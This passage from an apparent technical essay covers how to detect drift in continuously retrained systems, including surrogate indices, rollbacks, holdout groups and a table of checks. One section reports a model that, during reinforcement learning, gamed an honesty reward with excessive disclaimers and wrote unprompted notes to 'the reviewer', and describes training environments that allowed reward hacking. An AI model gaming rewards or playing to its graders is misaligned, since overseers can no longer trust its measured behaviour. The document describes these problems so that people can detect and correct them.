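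A switchback can't detect effects that build up slowly. If the new policy gradually made drivers want to quit, the same discouraged drivers would be working in both kinds of period, and the comparison would show no difference. Longer periods would help, but detecting a habit that takes three months to form would require periods of well over three months. Behdin and colleagues write that Lyft used switchbacks to validate the system's safety and performance before its global release, but a month of tests can't show what a system that keeps learning will do a year later.

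### Predicting outcomes that take months

Companies often can't wait for the outcome they care about, such as whether a subscriber renews after a year. A surrogate index, a method developed by Athey and colleagues, predicts the long-term outcome from short-term ones. Analysts first use historical records to estimate

$$h(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s, X = x],$$

where $Y$ is the long-term outcome, $S$ is a set of short-term measures and $X$ describes the user beforehand. They then run a short experiment and compare the average of $h(S,X)$ in the two groups.

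*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. The first is that nothing unmeasured affects both which version people get and how they respond, which random assignment ensures. The second, surrogacy, is that once we know $S$ and $X$, knowing which version a user had does not help us predict $Y$ any further. The third, comparability, is that $S$ and $X$ predict $Y$ equally well in the historical records and in the experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) notes that surrogacy and comparability require the relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes to stay the same.

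Training on the surrogate can break that relationship. Suppose that, in the past, 80 percent of subscribers who used an app often in their first month renewed, compared with 40 percent of the others. Half of subscribers were frequent users, so 60 percent renewed overall. A system trained on frequent use then learns to send nagging notifications, which turn another 10 percent of subscribers into frequent users without making them more likely to renew. The index now predicts that 64 percent will renew, but the actual rate is still 60 percent. If later versions used notifications to make everyone a frequent user, the prediction would rise to 80 percent while the actual rate stayed the same.

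A surrogate can mislead even before anyone optimises it. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) gives the example of a streaming service whose subscribers with more free time watch more and cancel less. A change could greatly increase viewing among people who would have stayed anyway and slightly reduce it among those close to cancelling. Total viewing would then rise while retention fell, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *PROXIMA* (2026) suggests checking whether a surrogate gives the wrong signal in particular groups of users, as an early warning of this failure.

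*Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes an even simpler surrogate used in industry, which multiplies the short-run effect on a metric by a conversion factor. In the extra-advertisements example above, any positive factor would predict a gain, but the final result is a loss.

A surrogate index is more likely to stay accurate when it is used for a single decision than when a system keeps training on it. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) uses one to choose which customers get price discounts, and the method works if discounts affect retention and revenue only through measures such as how much people read and spend soon afterwards. A product that updates every five hours would go through about 1,750 versions before its first users had been with it for a year. It would be safer to keep the surrogate out of the training reward and re-estimate it from past experiments as their long-term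 results arrive.

### What a rollback restores

If a check finds reward hacking, the obvious correction is to restore an earlier checkpoint. This works well in training that ends before release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, during reinforcement learning for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

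The company discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model learned the behaviour, and changed the training environments so that the model wouldn't learn it again. It could restart the tasks and didn't have to undo any habits outside the model. Changing the environments mattered as much as restoring the weights, because the model would probably have learned the same behaviour from the same rewards.

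A rollback removes only the problems that somebody finds. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults, including some that allowed reward hacking. It also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms.

After release, restoring the old weights doesn't undo the changes in users. In the earlier model of users who respond slowly, where a tenth of the remaining response arrives each week, about half of the change in users would remain seven weeks after a rollback, and about a tenth after 22 weeks. Real users may never go back to how they were. On X, for example, people who switch off the algorithm still see the accounts they followed because of it. Creators who have built an audience on angry posts may keep writing them, and customers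 who have left won't notice that the old version is back.

A rollback also leaves the logs in place. If a company restores January's weights and then retrains on data from February to June, it may teach the old model the same hack. Training on old conversations can pass on a habit even when the reward no longer favours it, as happened with emojis in Meta's chatbot. The company would need to record which version produced each conversation and exclude the affected ones. It would also need to roll back any reward model fitted to those conversations and any memories that agents stored during that time.

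It may be hard to decide how far to roll back. A sudden fault points to the update that introduced it, but if a system updates every five hours, a three-month drift spans more than 400 updates, many of them useful. Testing the old version on current users could also give the wrong answer, because their tastes may have changed since, for example, last year's feed was fitted to its audience.

A holdout group helps with both problems. It shows roughly when the outcomes of the two groups began to differ, and its members haven't adapted to the newer versions. If the company restores the checkpoint that the holdout group uses, everyone has the same model, as in Google's post-period. Any remaining difference between the groups measures what the rollback didn't undo.

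### Matching checks to kinds of drift

No single check detects every kind of drift. The fixed reference tests in the table include CUSUM.

| Kind of drift | Checks that can detect it | Checks that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets slightly worse with every update | Fixed reference test; holdout group | A/B test of each version against the last |
| Users' habits change over months | Holdout group; post-period; one-day samples | Short A/B test; switchback; fixed test questions |
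| Dissatisfied users leave | Totals over everyone originally assigned; retention | Averages over active users |
| Creators or suppliers adapt to the whole platform | Comparison of whole countries; showing old items again | Holdout group or A/B test that splits users |
| One version's behaviour spreads through shared training data | Groups that train on separate data; raising traffic in stages | A/B test with pooled data |
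| A small group of users suffers harm | Separate tests for each group | Overall averages |
| Individual agents learn bad habits from memory | Tracking each agent; reading its memory | Tests of the model with an empty memory |
| The proxy stops predicting the true objective | Waiting for long-term outcomes in a holdout comparison | The proxy itself; a surrogate index fitted to old data |
| The outside world changes, not the product | Holdout group or switchback, where both sides face the same events | A time series alone |
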